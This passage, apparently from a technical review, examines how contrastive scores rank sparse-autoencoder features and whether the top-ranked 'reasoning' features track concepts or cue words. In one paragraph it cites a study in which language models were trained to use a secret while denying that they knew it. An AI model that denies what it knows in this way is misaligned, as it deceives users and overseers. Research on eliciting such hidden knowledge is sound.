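The two versions behave differently as the sample grows. Suppose the researcher collects 100,000 prompts of each kind, and the rare feature is active on 300 concept prompts and still no contrastive ones. Chance can no longer explain the difference, but with ε = 0.01 the score is still 1.3. If the researcher instead adds one imaginary prompt whatever the sample size, the rare feature's score rises from 4 to 301, while the common feature's stays near 20. Whether the rare feature should rank first depends on the purpose. It is very specific, but it misses 99.7% of the concept prompts, so it may represent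 a narrow part of the concept.

A reasonable starting value for the smoothing constant is about 3/n, where n is the number of contrastive prompts. By a common statistical rule, a feature that is inactive on all n prompts could still have a true frequency as high as this on such text, with 95% confidence. The bound is 0.003 for 1,000 prompts and 0.01 for 300, so Ma and colleagues' constant is fairly cautious for their sample. The same constant would be too small in a study with 50 contrastive prompts, where the bound is 0.06.

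Another approach estimates the uncertainty directly. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared advice that changed an AI agent's next action with advice that did not, to find which words caused the change. They used a method from Monroe and colleagues (2008), which takes each word's log-odds in the two groups, after adding prior counts, and divides the difference by its standard error. The result is a z-score, which is low for rare words because their standard errors are large.

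The method separates the two invented features much more clearly than the ratio does. At α = 0.1, which is equivalent to ε = 0.0001, the smoothed ratio ranks the rare feature first. The differences in log-odds are almost equal, 3.4 for the rare feature and 3.5 for the common one, but the standard errors are about 3.2 and 0.23, so the z-scores are 1.1 and 15. Raising α to 10 only changes the z-scores to about 0.6 and 16. The z-score is much less sensitive to the constant than the ratio is because it already accounts for the number of observations.

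A drawback of the z-score is that it measures confidence that a difference exists rather than how specific the feature is to the concept. With α = 1, a feature active on 60% of concept prompts and 50% of contrastive prompts gets a z-score of 4.5, while one active on 1% and 0% gets only 2.3. The first difference is more certain, but the first feature is a poor detector of the concept.

### Constants that do other jobs

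Similar constants appear in other scores, where they can have quite different effects. Cywiński and Deja compare a feature's shares of the total activation and do not tune their δ. It prevents division by zero, which would occur only if every feature in the dictionary were inactive.

A small δ barely changes the ranking. Feature C, with totals of 1,100 and 1,000, has a score of about −0.00045, and still does with δ = 1. The score turns positive only when δ exceeds 100. Smoothing isn't needed to keep rare features from ranking high, because the formula subtracts shares instead of dividing them, and a feature active on three images in 1,000 usually has a tiny share.

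Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, uses the same score with a small δ for numerical stability, but counts only activations from the object in each image, as marked by a segmentation model. This removes background that the images share, which adjusting δ cannot do.

Gerlach's magnitude score is (c⁺ − c⁻) / (c⁻ + ε), where c⁺ and c⁻ are a feature's mean activations, when active, on the positive and contrastive prompts. A feature that is never active on the contrastive prompts scores c⁺/ε, so ε can determine the order. Suppose such a feature has a c⁺ of 2, and a competitor has a c⁺ of 20 and a c⁻ of 4. With ε = 0.001, they score 2,000 and about 4. The competitor ranks first only if ε is above about 0.57.

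Even then, the larger constant would lower the scores of features that activate weakly, when it should lower the scores of features that are active on few prompts. A feature that is active on a single concept prompt, with an activation of 500, has a c⁺ of 500 and would rank above both. This helps explain the magnitude score's poor results in Gerlach's comparison.

Gerlach's harmonic mean limits the rare feature's score. As the magnitude score grows without limit, the harmonic mean approaches twice the frequency difference, so the rare feature would get at most about 0.006, however small ε is.

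Gerlach's power score has an ε as well, but the exponent on the activation frequency does most of the work of holding back rare features. If the rare and common features activate equally strongly whenever they are active, their relative gaps are 1 and 0.95. Multiplying by (f⁺)^α, where α is now the exponent, gives:

- α = 0.01: 0.944 for the rare feature and 0.941 for the common one
- α = 0.2: 0.31 for the rare feature and 0.79 for the common one

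The order changes at an exponent of about 0.0105, just above the smallest that Gerlach tested.

Gerlach's ε has the units of an activation, so the right size depends on the model and the autoencoder. Activations have no common scale, unlike frequencies, where 0.01 always means one prompt in a hundred. One of Gerlach's features for joy in Gemma 2 9B has a mean activation of 23.0 on the concept prompts. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, Ma and colleagues' selected features average 558 on reasoning text. An ε of 1 would be about 4% of 23.0 but less than 0.2% of 558.

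The smoothed frequency ratio doesn't completely avoid the issue, because it needs a threshold for what counts as active. Ma and colleagues count a feature as active on a text if its maximum activation exceeds half the standard deviation of its baseline activations or 0.01, whichever is larger. The first threshold adjusts to the feature's scale, but the second is fixed and is negligible for features whose activations are in the hundreds.

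### Cut-offs and rewards for rarity

A researcher can also exclude rare cases instead of lowering their scores. Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, use a minimum-support rule that ignores tags with fewer than 50 occurrences. The rule is easy to state and check, but it drops a tag with 49 posts entirely while counting one with 50 in full.

A minimum of 50 posts with a given tag makes the estimate of f⁺ reasonably stable, but a feature can still be active on only two of those posts. Joshi and colleagues' filter counts the feature's own activity, but on general text, where a specific feature should be inactive. A safer rule would require the feature to be active on a minimum number of concept prompts and set no minimum for the contrastive prompts.

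Ma and colleagues set low minimum counts in a later step, when they look for the words that most strongly activate each feature. Single tokens must occur at least five times, two-token sequences three times, and three-token sequences twice. Without such limits, a token that occurs once in an unusual context could top the list, and a minimum of two occurrences still gives little protection against this.

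Other researchers reward rarity. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. To choose which features to show to a second model that had to guess the secret, they used a score inspired by TF-IDF, a formula from text search that favours words found in few documents:

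score = mean activation × log(1/d)

Here d is the feature's overall activation frequency. A feature that is always active scores zero, because log(1) is zero. With natural logarithms, the multiplier is about 0.7 for a feature active half the time, 4.6 for one active 1% of the time and 9.2 for one active 0.01% of the time. A dense feature with a mean activation of 60 and a d of 50% would score 42, while a feature with a mean activation of 5 and a d of 0.01% would score 46.

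Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, adapted this score for the sparse autoencoder pipeline that they compared with their own search method. They strengthened the preference for rarity by first listing features with an activation frequency below 1%, then adding more frequent ones only if there was room. They found that the more frequent features were generally uninterpretable and had vague descriptions.

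This method and smoothing measure rarity on different text, so they are not opposites, even though they look that way. Balasubramanian and Feizi take d from published activation statistics for the dictionary, whereas smoothing penalises a feature for being active on too few of the concept prompts. A good feature for a narrow concept should be rare in general text but frequent when the concept is present, so it can do well under both.

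However, a TF-IDF score does not correct for small samples. When Balasubramanian and Feizi looked for a secret word, they read the activations at only one token of each prompt. A very rare feature that happens to be active on that token gets the full weight for rarity, and there are no other tokens from the prompt to check whether the activation was a fluke. If a feature was never active in the text used to estimate d, its score is infinite, so TF-IDF needs its own smoothing constant.

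### Confounds survive smoothing

Smoothing reduces errors from small counts, but it can't help when a feature is reliably active on the concept prompts for the wrong reason. Suppose a search for reasoning features finds one that responds to the word "wait", which is common in step-by-step solutions. It is active on 60% of the reasoning texts and 1% of the others. With ε = 0.01, its smoothed ratio is 30.5. If each set has 1,000 texts, this ratio is based on about 600 active texts, so there is no small count to correct.

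Heavier smoothing can even favour such a feature. Suppose another feature actually represents going back to correct an earlier step, and is active on 8% of reasoning texts and no others. With ε = 0.001 it scores 81, ahead of the "wait" feature's 55. With ε = 0.01 it scores 9 and falls well behind. This happens because heavier smoothing favours features that are active more often, and words that accompany a concept are often more frequent than any one part of the concept.

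The smoothed ratio did little to exclude features driven by particular tokens in Ma and colleagues' experiments. They used it to select 100 candidate reasoning features in one layer of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, then inserted a few tokens associated with each feature into text without reasoning. For 96 of the 100, this raised the activation enough for them to class the feature as token-driven to some degree. The effect was large for 65, medium for 14 and small for 17. On the same layer and dataset, selecting by Cohen's d gave 90 token-driven features and ROC-AUC gave 95.

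Small counts can't explain these numbers, because Ma and colleagues had already filtered out the rare features that smoothing is meant to rank lower. Nearly all the well-supported features they selected were still sensitive to a few words.

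## How much does the ranking depend on the prompts and on activation size?

A contrastive score measures what differs between two sets of prompts, so choosing the contrastive prompts is part of defining the concept. The intended concept is rarely the only difference. If a researcher compares texts about horses with texts about tax law, features for animals, the countryside and informal writing can all rank near the top. If the researcher compares the same horse texts with texts about donkeys, most of those features no longer rank near the top.

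### What each contrast leaves in

General text is the broadest contrast. Joshi and colleagues compared up to 200 long-form answers from a medical, financial or legal dataset with their 200 Wikipedia passages. Features for common grammar and punctuation are active in both sets and largely cancel out. The comparison still picks up every other difference between a medical answer and an encyclopedia article, including format and technical style. This does little harm if the aim is to steer a model towards a whole domain, as it was here, but it could mislead someone looking for a feature that represents disease.

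Cywiński and Deja instead compared images of one object with images of other objects. Baker used the same score with 20 objects, so a search for horse features compares horses with 19 other objects. This removes features common to all the objects but, as with French and Spanish, does little to remove features shared by only a few. If a feature is equally active on horses and bears and silent on the other 18 objects, its difference of means is only about 5% smaller than if it were active on horses alone. Subtracting the highest of the 19 means, instead of their average, would remove the shared feature.

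Pictures of horses also tend to contain grass, so the ranking can select grass features for "horse". Baker reduces this problem by masking out the background and generating every object from the same templates ("a horse in the jungle"). Features for fur, legs and the colour brown are still selected. Some background features may be too, because the image generator's transformer blocks pass information between patches.

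It is unclear how much the masks help. In Baker's tests, the unmasked method of Cywiński and Deja scored 0.960 on a combined measure of removing an object and preserving the others, while the masked method scored 0.911. The two methods also choose the number of features differently, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of masking.

The tightest contrast uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the target concept. *PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to erase concepts from image generators. If the target were "horse", for example, "a horse beside a barn at sunset" would be matched with "a barn at sunset". *PEAK* scores each feature separately on the two sets of prompts, multiplying its average strength by how often it is among the most active features during image generation. It keeps a feature only if its score is above a percentile cut-off for the target prompts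 and not above the corresponding cut-off for the matched ones. A dense feature that scores above both cut-offs is therefore dropped, even if it is somewhat stronger on the target prompts.

This rule can also discard the right feature. If the remaining words imply the target, as "a saddle and reins in a stable" might, the generator could draw a horse anyway. The horse feature would then be prominent in both sets.

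Matching is harder in ordinary text, because removing a concept usually changes the sentence in other ways. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) studied how Gemma 3 4B represents contradictions and paradoxes, using a coherent control for each one. One statement describes a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and its control is "A square is drawn inside a circle." The impossible statement is longer and more technical, so a feature for precise definitions could separate this pair.

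Lee tested whether classifiers could pick out the coherent statements from their length or wording alone. Their balanced accuracy was at most 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. But every coherent statement in the study is also a control, so anything else the controls share could still be mistaken for coherence.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, combine an easy contrast with a hard one. They asked small language models 20 introspective questions, such as "what fascinates you?", and gave them 20 practical tasks, such as writing a recipe. They then sorted the answers of one model, Qwen3-1.7B, into three pools:

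- A: 1,633 introspective answers containing at least one of eight words, such as "consciousness" or "reality"
- B: 367 introspective answers containing none of them
- C: 1,994 practical answers

If a, b and c are a feature's mean activations in the three pools, its score is

s = ½ [z(a − b) + z(a − c)]

where z converts each difference into standard deviations from the average difference in the dictionary. Comparing A with C alone would let through features for talking about oneself. Those features should largely cancel between A and B, because both pools answer the same questions.

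However, averaging does not require a feature to do well on both contrasts. A feature with z-scores of 0 and 20 averages 10 and ranks above a feature with 8 and 8. Using the lower z-score would reverse that order. The pools also depend on the word list. The words "nature" and "universe" met the criteria, but the researchers left them out as too generic. Including them would have moved 142 answers, more than a third of pool B, from B to A.

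### Two reasoning datasets, two lists

The concept prompts matter as much as the contrastive ones. Ma and colleagues searched for reasoning features using two datasets, with the same general text as the contrast each time. s1K has 1,000 difficult mathematics problems, and General Inquiry has 6,000 questions from many fields, both with detailed reasoning written out. Across three layers in each of two Gemma 3 models, the top-100 lists from the two datasets shared only 11 to 32 features, a Jaccard similarity of 0.058 to 0.190. If the top features represented reasoning in general, the lists should have overlapped much more.

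This overlap is still far more than expected by chance, since two random lists of 100 from a dictionary of 16,384 features would share 0.6 features on average. A general reasoning feature could be among those the lists share. Ma and colleagues had a language model examine the shared features that did not respond to a few inserted tokens. It attributed them all to something other than reasoning, such as mathematical notation, formal connecting phrases or remarks about one's own thinking.

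The Jaccard figures probably make the search look less stable than it is. A feature that ranks 90th on one dataset and 110th on the other counts as a mismatch, though it may have a high AUC on both. A better test would take the features selected on s1K and measure their AUC on General Inquiry. Comparing the features selected on two random halves of s1K would also help, because some of the turnover must come from sampling.

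The low overlap could mean that the search found two different concepts, or that it failed. Working through a hard mathematics problem and answering a general question may well require different abilities. A large dictionary could have separate features for each, in which case the search worked and "reasoning" was too broad a label. But the search could also have selected features for subject matter. The contrastive text covered different subjects from s1K, so a feature for equations could separate the two as easily as a feature for deduction could.

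Differences in subject matter seem more likely to explain many of the unshared features, and matched prompts could test this. The test would compare s1K with mathematical text that lacks worked reasoning, and General Inquiry with direct answers to the same questions. If the overlap rose substantially, differences in subject would have caused much of the disagreement. If it stayed low, the case for two kinds of reasoning would be stronger. Either way, a high rank on one dataset is not enough to call something a reasoning feature.

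### Features that separate the sets by luck

With few prompts, a feature can separate the concept prompts from the contrastive ones perfectly by chance. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, each active on a random half of all prompts, independently of the others and of the concept. With five prompts a side, each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being active on all five concept prompts and none of the contrastive ones. About 16 features will therefore separate the sets perfectly, with an AUC of 1. With ten prompts a side, the expected number falls to about 0.016.

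Most real features are much rarer than this. A feature active on 5% of prompts will almost never separate the sets perfectly by chance, but among 16,384 such features, about 290 would by chance be active on at least two of the five concept prompts and on none of the contrastive ones. Real features are also not independent. If two concept prompts mention money, several features related to money may rise together, and their agreement can be mistaken for independent evidence.

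One defence is to correct the p-values for the number of features tested. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the feature has nothing to do with the concept. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of features. Ma and colleagues required a corrected p-value of at most 0.01, which for 16,384 features means an uncorrected value of at most about 0.0000006.

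Five prompts a side can never meet this standard. The study used the Mann–Whitney test, which depends only on the order of the activations, so even perfect separation of five prompts from five gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.008. Meeting the standard takes at least 13 prompts a side. With the study's 1,000 texts a side, quite small differences can pass, so the correction screens out chance differences but not irrelevant features.

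A permutation test estimates how high the best feature would score by luck. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen shuffled their answers among the pools 200 times and recorded the largest difference in mean activation between A and C each time. These largest differences averaged 1.43, and none came close to the 31.55 found in the real data. This rules out luck for the easy contrast, between talk of consciousness and recipes, but they did not test the harder contrast between A and B. The feature with the 31.55 difference ranked only 15th on their combined score, while the top-ranked feature had a difference of 11.87.

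They also used a bootstrap to check whether the ranking depended on a few unusual answers. They randomly drew a new pool of the same size from each pool of answers, allowing repeats, and ranked the features again. They did this 500 times and recorded each feature's inclusion rate, the share of rankings in which it reached the top 50. All 12 of their main features had a rate of 100%, but their exact ranks were less certain. In 95% of the rankings, the top feature stayed in first or second place, while a feature labelled "wonder/cosmos" ranged from 3rd to 22nd, so a researcher who kept only the top three could easily have missed it.

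Even a rate of 100% is weak evidence about new prompts, because every resampled answer came from the same 40 prompts, with about 100 answers to each. A feature that responds to some quirk of the 20 introspective questions would also have had a high inclusion rate. Resampling whole questions, with all their answers, would be a stricter test. The bootstrap covered only Qwen. The A–B contrast is much less reliable for Gemma-2-2B, because pool B had only 47 answers.

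The most direct check is to select features on one set of prompts and measure them on held-out prompts. Related prompts have to stay on the same side of the split, or the check is too easy. Baker holds out 20% of the images and keeps all the patches of an image in the same group. But Baker ranks the features using all the images before splitting them, so the held-out images test how many features to keep, not whether the ranking generalizes to new images.

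Lee's study shows the difference these precautions make. Its 85 statements form 17 families, each with a puzzle, three rewordings and a control. Lee trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to distinguish coherent from incoherent statements, and kept each family together when splitting the data. Balanced accuracy peaked at 0.79, with a permutation p-value of 0.0005. After correction for the 35 depths tested, the p-value was still only 0.0175.

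The search for features had no such protection. Lee used the same 85 statements to select two features for each of four labels (coherent, contradiction, paradox and underdetermined) and to display their activations. A feature had to be active on at least 5% of a label's statements, but only 12 statements were underdetermined, so a feature active on just one of them met this threshold.

One of the selected features was active on three of the 32 paradoxes (9%) and on none of the other statements. If a feature is active on three of the 85 statements at random, there is a 5% chance that all three are paradoxes, and a large dictionary contains many features that could match by chance. The three statements could even be rewordings of a single puzzle. Lee acknowledges that the same examples were used to select and display the features, and calls the features candidates, not identifications.

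### Long activation vectors and dense features

Some of Lee's other candidates, by contrast, were active on nearly every statement and differed between labels only in strength. For several of these dense features, strength was closely correlated with the norm (overall length) of the model's activation vector. The correlations reached 0.91 in absolute value, so the norm alone could account for up to about 83% of the variation in such a feature.

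The encoder takes a dot product with the activation vector, so a vector that is 9% longer but points the same way gives a dot product 9% larger. Longer vectors alone could therefore produce the 9% rise that put the invented feature C first by difference of means, even if C had no connection with the concept.

Ranking by Cohen's d does not remove the effect of activation size, because a consistent difference in norm produces a consistent difference in feature activation. A researcher can check how strongly each top feature correlates with the norm, as Lee did, or compare concept and contrastive prompts whose activations have similar norms.

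The effect can be extreme in some models, where a few entries of the activation vector take enormous values on certain tokens, often the first, almost regardless of the text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models in which 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lies along a single direction, mainly because of these massive activations. An autoencoder can reconstruct that direction with one feature, or with several that each point partly along it and cancel each other's errors. Common training objectives don't determine which solution it learns, so two autoencoders trained from different random starts can split the direction among their features differently.

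Some prominent features are unreliable. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's features by how much ablating each one harmed the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second dictionary trained on the same data, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

This result concerns ablation damage, so it may not carry over directly to contrastive scores. But features that reconstruct a very large component of the activation vector are likely to have large activations, so a modest difference between the two sets of prompts along that direction could put them at the top of a ranking by difference of means. The researcher might then attribute the concept to a feature that another training run would not have produced.

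Leaving out the first token helps in some models. It reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share remains 99.7%. Joshi and colleagues similarly exclude the special token that marks the end of a text, so that it doesn't distort their averages. Delisle and Tan also found that removing features aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking made the top 50 much more reproducible, without retraining. Those features made up only about 1% of the features in use, so the same filter would remove few candidates from a contrastive search. The filter matters less for the two Gemma 2 models they tested, whose most damaging features usually recurred.

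Many dense features carry real information, so deleting all of them would discard it. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features active on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions of the dense features from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on the result, which learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other features, the new autoencoder did learn dense features. This suggests that dense features come from something in the model, not from a fault in the autoencoder's training.

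This and the instability across training runs suggest that a dominant direction can be real even when a dictionary divides it among features arbitrarily.

Sun and colleagues also worked out what many dense features do. One is active on 16% of tokens and mainly affects how likely the model is to produce tokens beginning with R. Others track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Position features are a particular risk in a contrastive search because they can separate two sets of prompts simply because the sets differ in length. Giving both sets the same range of lengths reduces this risk without removing any features.

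Another group of features seems to change meaning with context. In one text, a pair of opposing features distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered with such pairs and asked a language model judge which of the two features the resulting text matched. For the most responsive pairs, the judge was unsure in only 2–5% of cases when it saw examples of the features' activity from the same text, but in 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. If all the concept prompts came from one article about a casino sale, a feature like this could rank highly but mean something different in other texts.

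Whether a dense feature belongs in the results depends on the concept. A feature for English should be active on most tokens of an English text, so a frequency filter could remove it. But a feature active on 30% of all tokens is a poor candidate for the concept of horses, no matter how large its difference of means is.

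## Do top-ranked features track the concept or the words that accompany it?

A contrastive score can rank a feature that responds only to phrases like "wait" or "let me check" as highly as one that represents reasoning, because both can separate reasoning from ordinary text equally well. Ma and colleagues tested which kind the scores select. In most of their experiments, the top-ranked features tracked the phrasing. But the evidence is much stronger for some models than for others, and the tests are so strict that even a feature that represents reasoning might fail them.

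### The case for reasoning features

The most detailed case for reasoning features is *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* by Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), first circulated in 2025. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a version of Meta's Llama that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They began with a list of words rather than contrasting whole texts. To build the list, they compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that were much more common in the reasoning and that suggest uncertainty, exploration or second thoughts.

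Their score, called ReasonScore, builds on the one that Cywiński and Deja used for images:

ReasonScore = (share of activation near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share of activation elsewhere)

The shares are calculated as in that earlier score, and "near" means from two tokens before a listed word to three tokens after it. H is an entropy term that equals 1 if the feature responds equally to all ten words and 0 if it responds to only one. A feature that responds equally to two of the ten has an H of 0.30, which cuts the first part of its score by more than half. Galichin and colleagues inspected the top 200 of 65,536 features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to reflect uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

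Features chosen this way are active near reasoning words by construction, so the claim that they track reasoning needs other evidence. Some of it comes from steering the model with one feature at a time, at twice the feature's maximum activation, on three benchmarks. Six features improved accuracy on all three. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, which has 30 competition problems. One feature raised accuracy there from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems, and the other five features gained one or two. On MATH-500, which has 500 mathematics problems, the gains were at most 2.2 points. The researchers had also used MATH-500 to pick the most promising of the 46 features, which tends to inflate the result. Steering usually made the reasoning longer, by up to 20.5%, but the feature with the best AIME result made it slightly shorter, so extra length can't explain that gain.

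Comparisons between dictionaries provide other evidence. None of the 46 features had a close match in a dictionary trained on the original Llama reading general text, and only 4% had one after the dictionary received further training on reasoning text. When the activations also came from the reasoning model, 51% to 60% had a match. These results count against the simplest sceptical reading, because a feature that merely recognises "wait" ought to appear whenever any model reads "wait". They are easier to reconcile with the possibility that the reasoning model, having learned to write such words, has features for being about to write them. The comparison could also miss a feature whose direction shifted between models, as Galichin and colleagues acknowledge.

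In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared two small models' activations on school mathematics problems with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. They reported that copying a small set of features from the chain-of-thought runs into the other runs raised the log-probability of the answer. Claims like these have spread, and in May 2026 *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* cited ReasonScore as "direct evidence" that sparse features can expose internal reasoning mechanisms.

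Ma and colleagues explain the steering results differently. If a feature represents the word "wait", amplifying it makes the model write "wait" more often, and a model that has learned to reason tends to recheck its work after writing that word. Its answers may therefore improve even though the feature carries no information about the reasoning.

### Why a sparse code might keep the cue

There is also a mathematical reason to expect features for cues. Ma and colleagues write an activation vector on reasoning text as

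h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that recurs in reasoning, such as "wait", and a is its strength. The second term represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing and the division into steps. This variation, g, is random and spread evenly across k − 1 other directions. Its expected squared length, or energy, is 1, so the second term has an expected energy of b² regardless of k.

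To isolate the effect of sparsity, they give the decoder exactly the right k directions, all at right angles to one another. The code z is whatever minimises

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the columns of W are the k directions and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z. Without the penalty, the code would reproduce h perfectly. With it, every coordinate moves towards zero by λ/2, and any coordinate smaller than λ/2 becomes zero.

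If a = b and λ = 0.2b, the cue's coordinate falls only from b to 0.9b. The variation loses much more because its energy is spread across many directions. Its typical coordinate has a size of b/√(k − 1), which shrinks as k grows, while the threshold stays at 0.1b. With 100 directions, the typical size is also 0.1b, and about a third of the coordinates exceed the threshold. With 900 directions, the typical size is 0.033b, and only about one coordinate in 370 does.

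The theorem puts an upper limit on the energy that the code can be expected to recover from the variation:

b² · 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

φ is the standard normal density, and u is the threshold divided by the typical size of a coordinate. The proof also contains an exact expression, which gives even lower values. For λ/b = 0.2:

| Directions of variation (k − 1) | u | Upper limit, share of b² | Exact value |
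|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 400 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 900 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

A similar theorem covers TopK. A code that keeps the ten largest coordinates recovers at most 19% of b² on average when there are 900 directions of variation. In either case, a contrastive search would find the cue's feature first, because it is strongly active on every reasoning text and each of the other features is active on only a few.

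The theorem assumes that reasoning occupies many directions, and it shows that sparse coding favours whatever occupies few. None of this shows that sparse autoencoders prefer words to concepts, because the derivation doesn't require v₁ to be a word. If the model had a single stable direction for going back to correct a mistake, the code would keep that direction just as easily.

It also assumes unusually difficult variation, present in all k − 1 directions at once. The usual argument for sparse autoencoders is that few features are active on any one token. Suppose each piece of reasoning used only five of the 900 directions, all equally strongly. Each coordinate would be about 0.45b, well above the threshold, and the code would keep about 60% of the energy. A real autoencoder also has to learn its directions, which are not all at right angles, and its encoder only approximates the best code.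 Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments, not as an account of training. They also distinguish it from feature absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over part of a broader one's role.

### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

In the experiments, a feature counts as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three conditions:

- It is reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text.
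- It stays inactive on text that borrows phrases from reasoning but contains no reasoning.
- It stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

Contrastive selection addresses only the first condition. Ma and colleagues took the top 100 features by Cohen's d in 14 main configurations, which paired seven model layers with the s1K and General Inquiry datasets. (The two datasets selected largely different features.)

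To test the second condition, they found the ten tokens on which each feature had the highest mean activation in the reasoning texts. They inserted three of these into ordinary 64-token passages, where they made up about 5% of the text. They tried eight insertion strategies, including placing the tokens at the start, scattering them, replacing random words with them, and inserting sequences of two or three tokens. For each strategy, they compared 500 passages with insertions to 500 without and computed Cohen's d for the change in activation.

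The largest of the eight effects determined the feature's class. A feature was token-driven if d was at least 0.8, partially token-driven if it was from 0.5 to 0.8, and weakly token-driven if it was from 0.2 to 0.5. If the effect was smaller or not statistically significant, the feature was context-dependent. The table shows the percentage of selected features in any of the three token-driven classes, with the percentage that had a large effect in brackets. The last three rows are for additional models.

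| Model and layer | s1K | General Inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 17 | 79 (54) | 83 (47) |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 45 (23) | 56 (33) |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 27 | 75 (38) | 64 (29) |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17 | 90 (58) | 79 (46) |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | 90 (63) | 78 (47) |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | 89 (66) | 72 (39) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 77 (46) | 59 (25) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 83 (37) | 67 (26) |
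| Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 46 (8) | 43 (6) |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 56 (2) | 43 (1) |

In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the features were token-driven to some degree. The average was 74%, and 44% had a large effect. For Gemma-3-4B on s1K, inserting a few tokens shifted the features by an average d of 1.40 to 1.47, more than the difference of about 0.9 between real reasoning and ordinary text.

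In the Gemma 2 models, by contrast, insertion shifted features by an average of only 0.21 to 0.29, less than half of the 0.60 to 0.76 that separated reasoning from ordinary text. It had a large effect on almost none of them. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that these features rely less on individual tokens, but not as evidence that they represent reasoning. The dictionaries for the two Gemma generations come from different releases, so the dictionaries could explain the contrast as much as the models do.

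Each feature is classed by the largest of its eight effects, but a feature is unlikely to reach even the weakest class by chance. With 500 passages in each group, d has a standard error of about 0.06, so a feature that doesn't respond to the tokens at all would have less than a 1% chance of reaching 0.2 in any of eight attempts. However, a feature in the weakest class may shift by only a fifth of a standard deviation when "wait" appears and still respond mainly to something else. The 44% with large effects is therefore a safer estimate of how many features largely follow the words.

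Average activations can also exaggerate the effect of inserting tokens. For Gemma-3-12B at layer 22 on s1K, a few very large activations dominate the means, which were 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning. Insertion closed about 94% of the gap between ordinary text and reasoning when measured by these means, but only about 36% when measured by the medians, which were 26, 69 and 144.

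The DeepSeek row uses the dictionary in which Galichin and colleagues found their 46 features, but it doesn't test those features directly, because Ma and colleagues selected theirs by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore. Running the insertion test on the 46 would be an obvious next step, especially since Galichin and colleagues relied heavily on a list of words to choose them.

### Searching for counterexamples

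Context-dependent features then faced a harder test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro received a feature's top tokens and several reasoning texts that strongly activated it, and proposed what the feature might detect. Gemini then tried to write two kinds of counterexample. A false positive was a text without reasoning that raised the feature above half its maximum activation on the reasoning texts. A false negative was a paraphrase of one of those texts that kept the reasoning but left the feature below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once three of each had met these thresholds. It then gave a verdict on the feature.

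The main configurations produced 364 context-dependent features, and Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 from each configuration, 248 in all. None of the 248 passed, and Gemini classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. Another 117 features from Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma 2 models also failed. If the 248 were a random sample and every verdict were right, the 3/n rule used earlier for smoothing would put the share of genuine features among such candidates at no more than about 1.2%.

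The published examples show how a feature could pass the insertion test and still track phrasing. Feature 4010 in Gemma-3-4B responds to "First, I need to", which is longer than the two- and three-token sequences in the insertion test. It was as active on a passage about wiping a table as on a plan for solving a problem. When Gemini reworded a sum about marbles so that it began "Start by noting", the feature barely activated, although the arithmetic was the same. That is good evidence against calling it a reasoning feature.

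Other examples are less convincing. One supposed false positive for feature 14872 describes someone working out whether car tyres need air. The person looks for the recommended pressure and tries to identify the low tyre, which is arguably simple practical reasoning. A paraphrase for feature 491 replaces a plan for answering a question about AI ethics with a statement about where ethical risks arise. This keeps the topic but removes the planning, so a feature for planning should not activate on it. Gemini proposed the explanations, wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdicts, so an error in how it identifies reasoning could affect all three.

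### Would a sound feature pass?

A search for counterexamples can show that a feature makes mistakes, but not how often. Suppose a feature wrongly activates on 10% of the false-positive candidates and wrongly stays silent on 10% of the paraphrases. If Gemini used all ten rounds, it would write 50 candidates of each kind. Assuming the errors are independent, it would have about a 79% chance of finding at least three errors of each kind, so the feature would usually fail despite being right on 90% of the texts designed to fool it.

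Most of the features did worse than that. Of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, 75% needed only one or two. The 31% that finished in a single round failed on at least three of the five false positives and three of the five paraphrases. The objection is stronger for the few features that took longer, including three that ran for all ten rounds.

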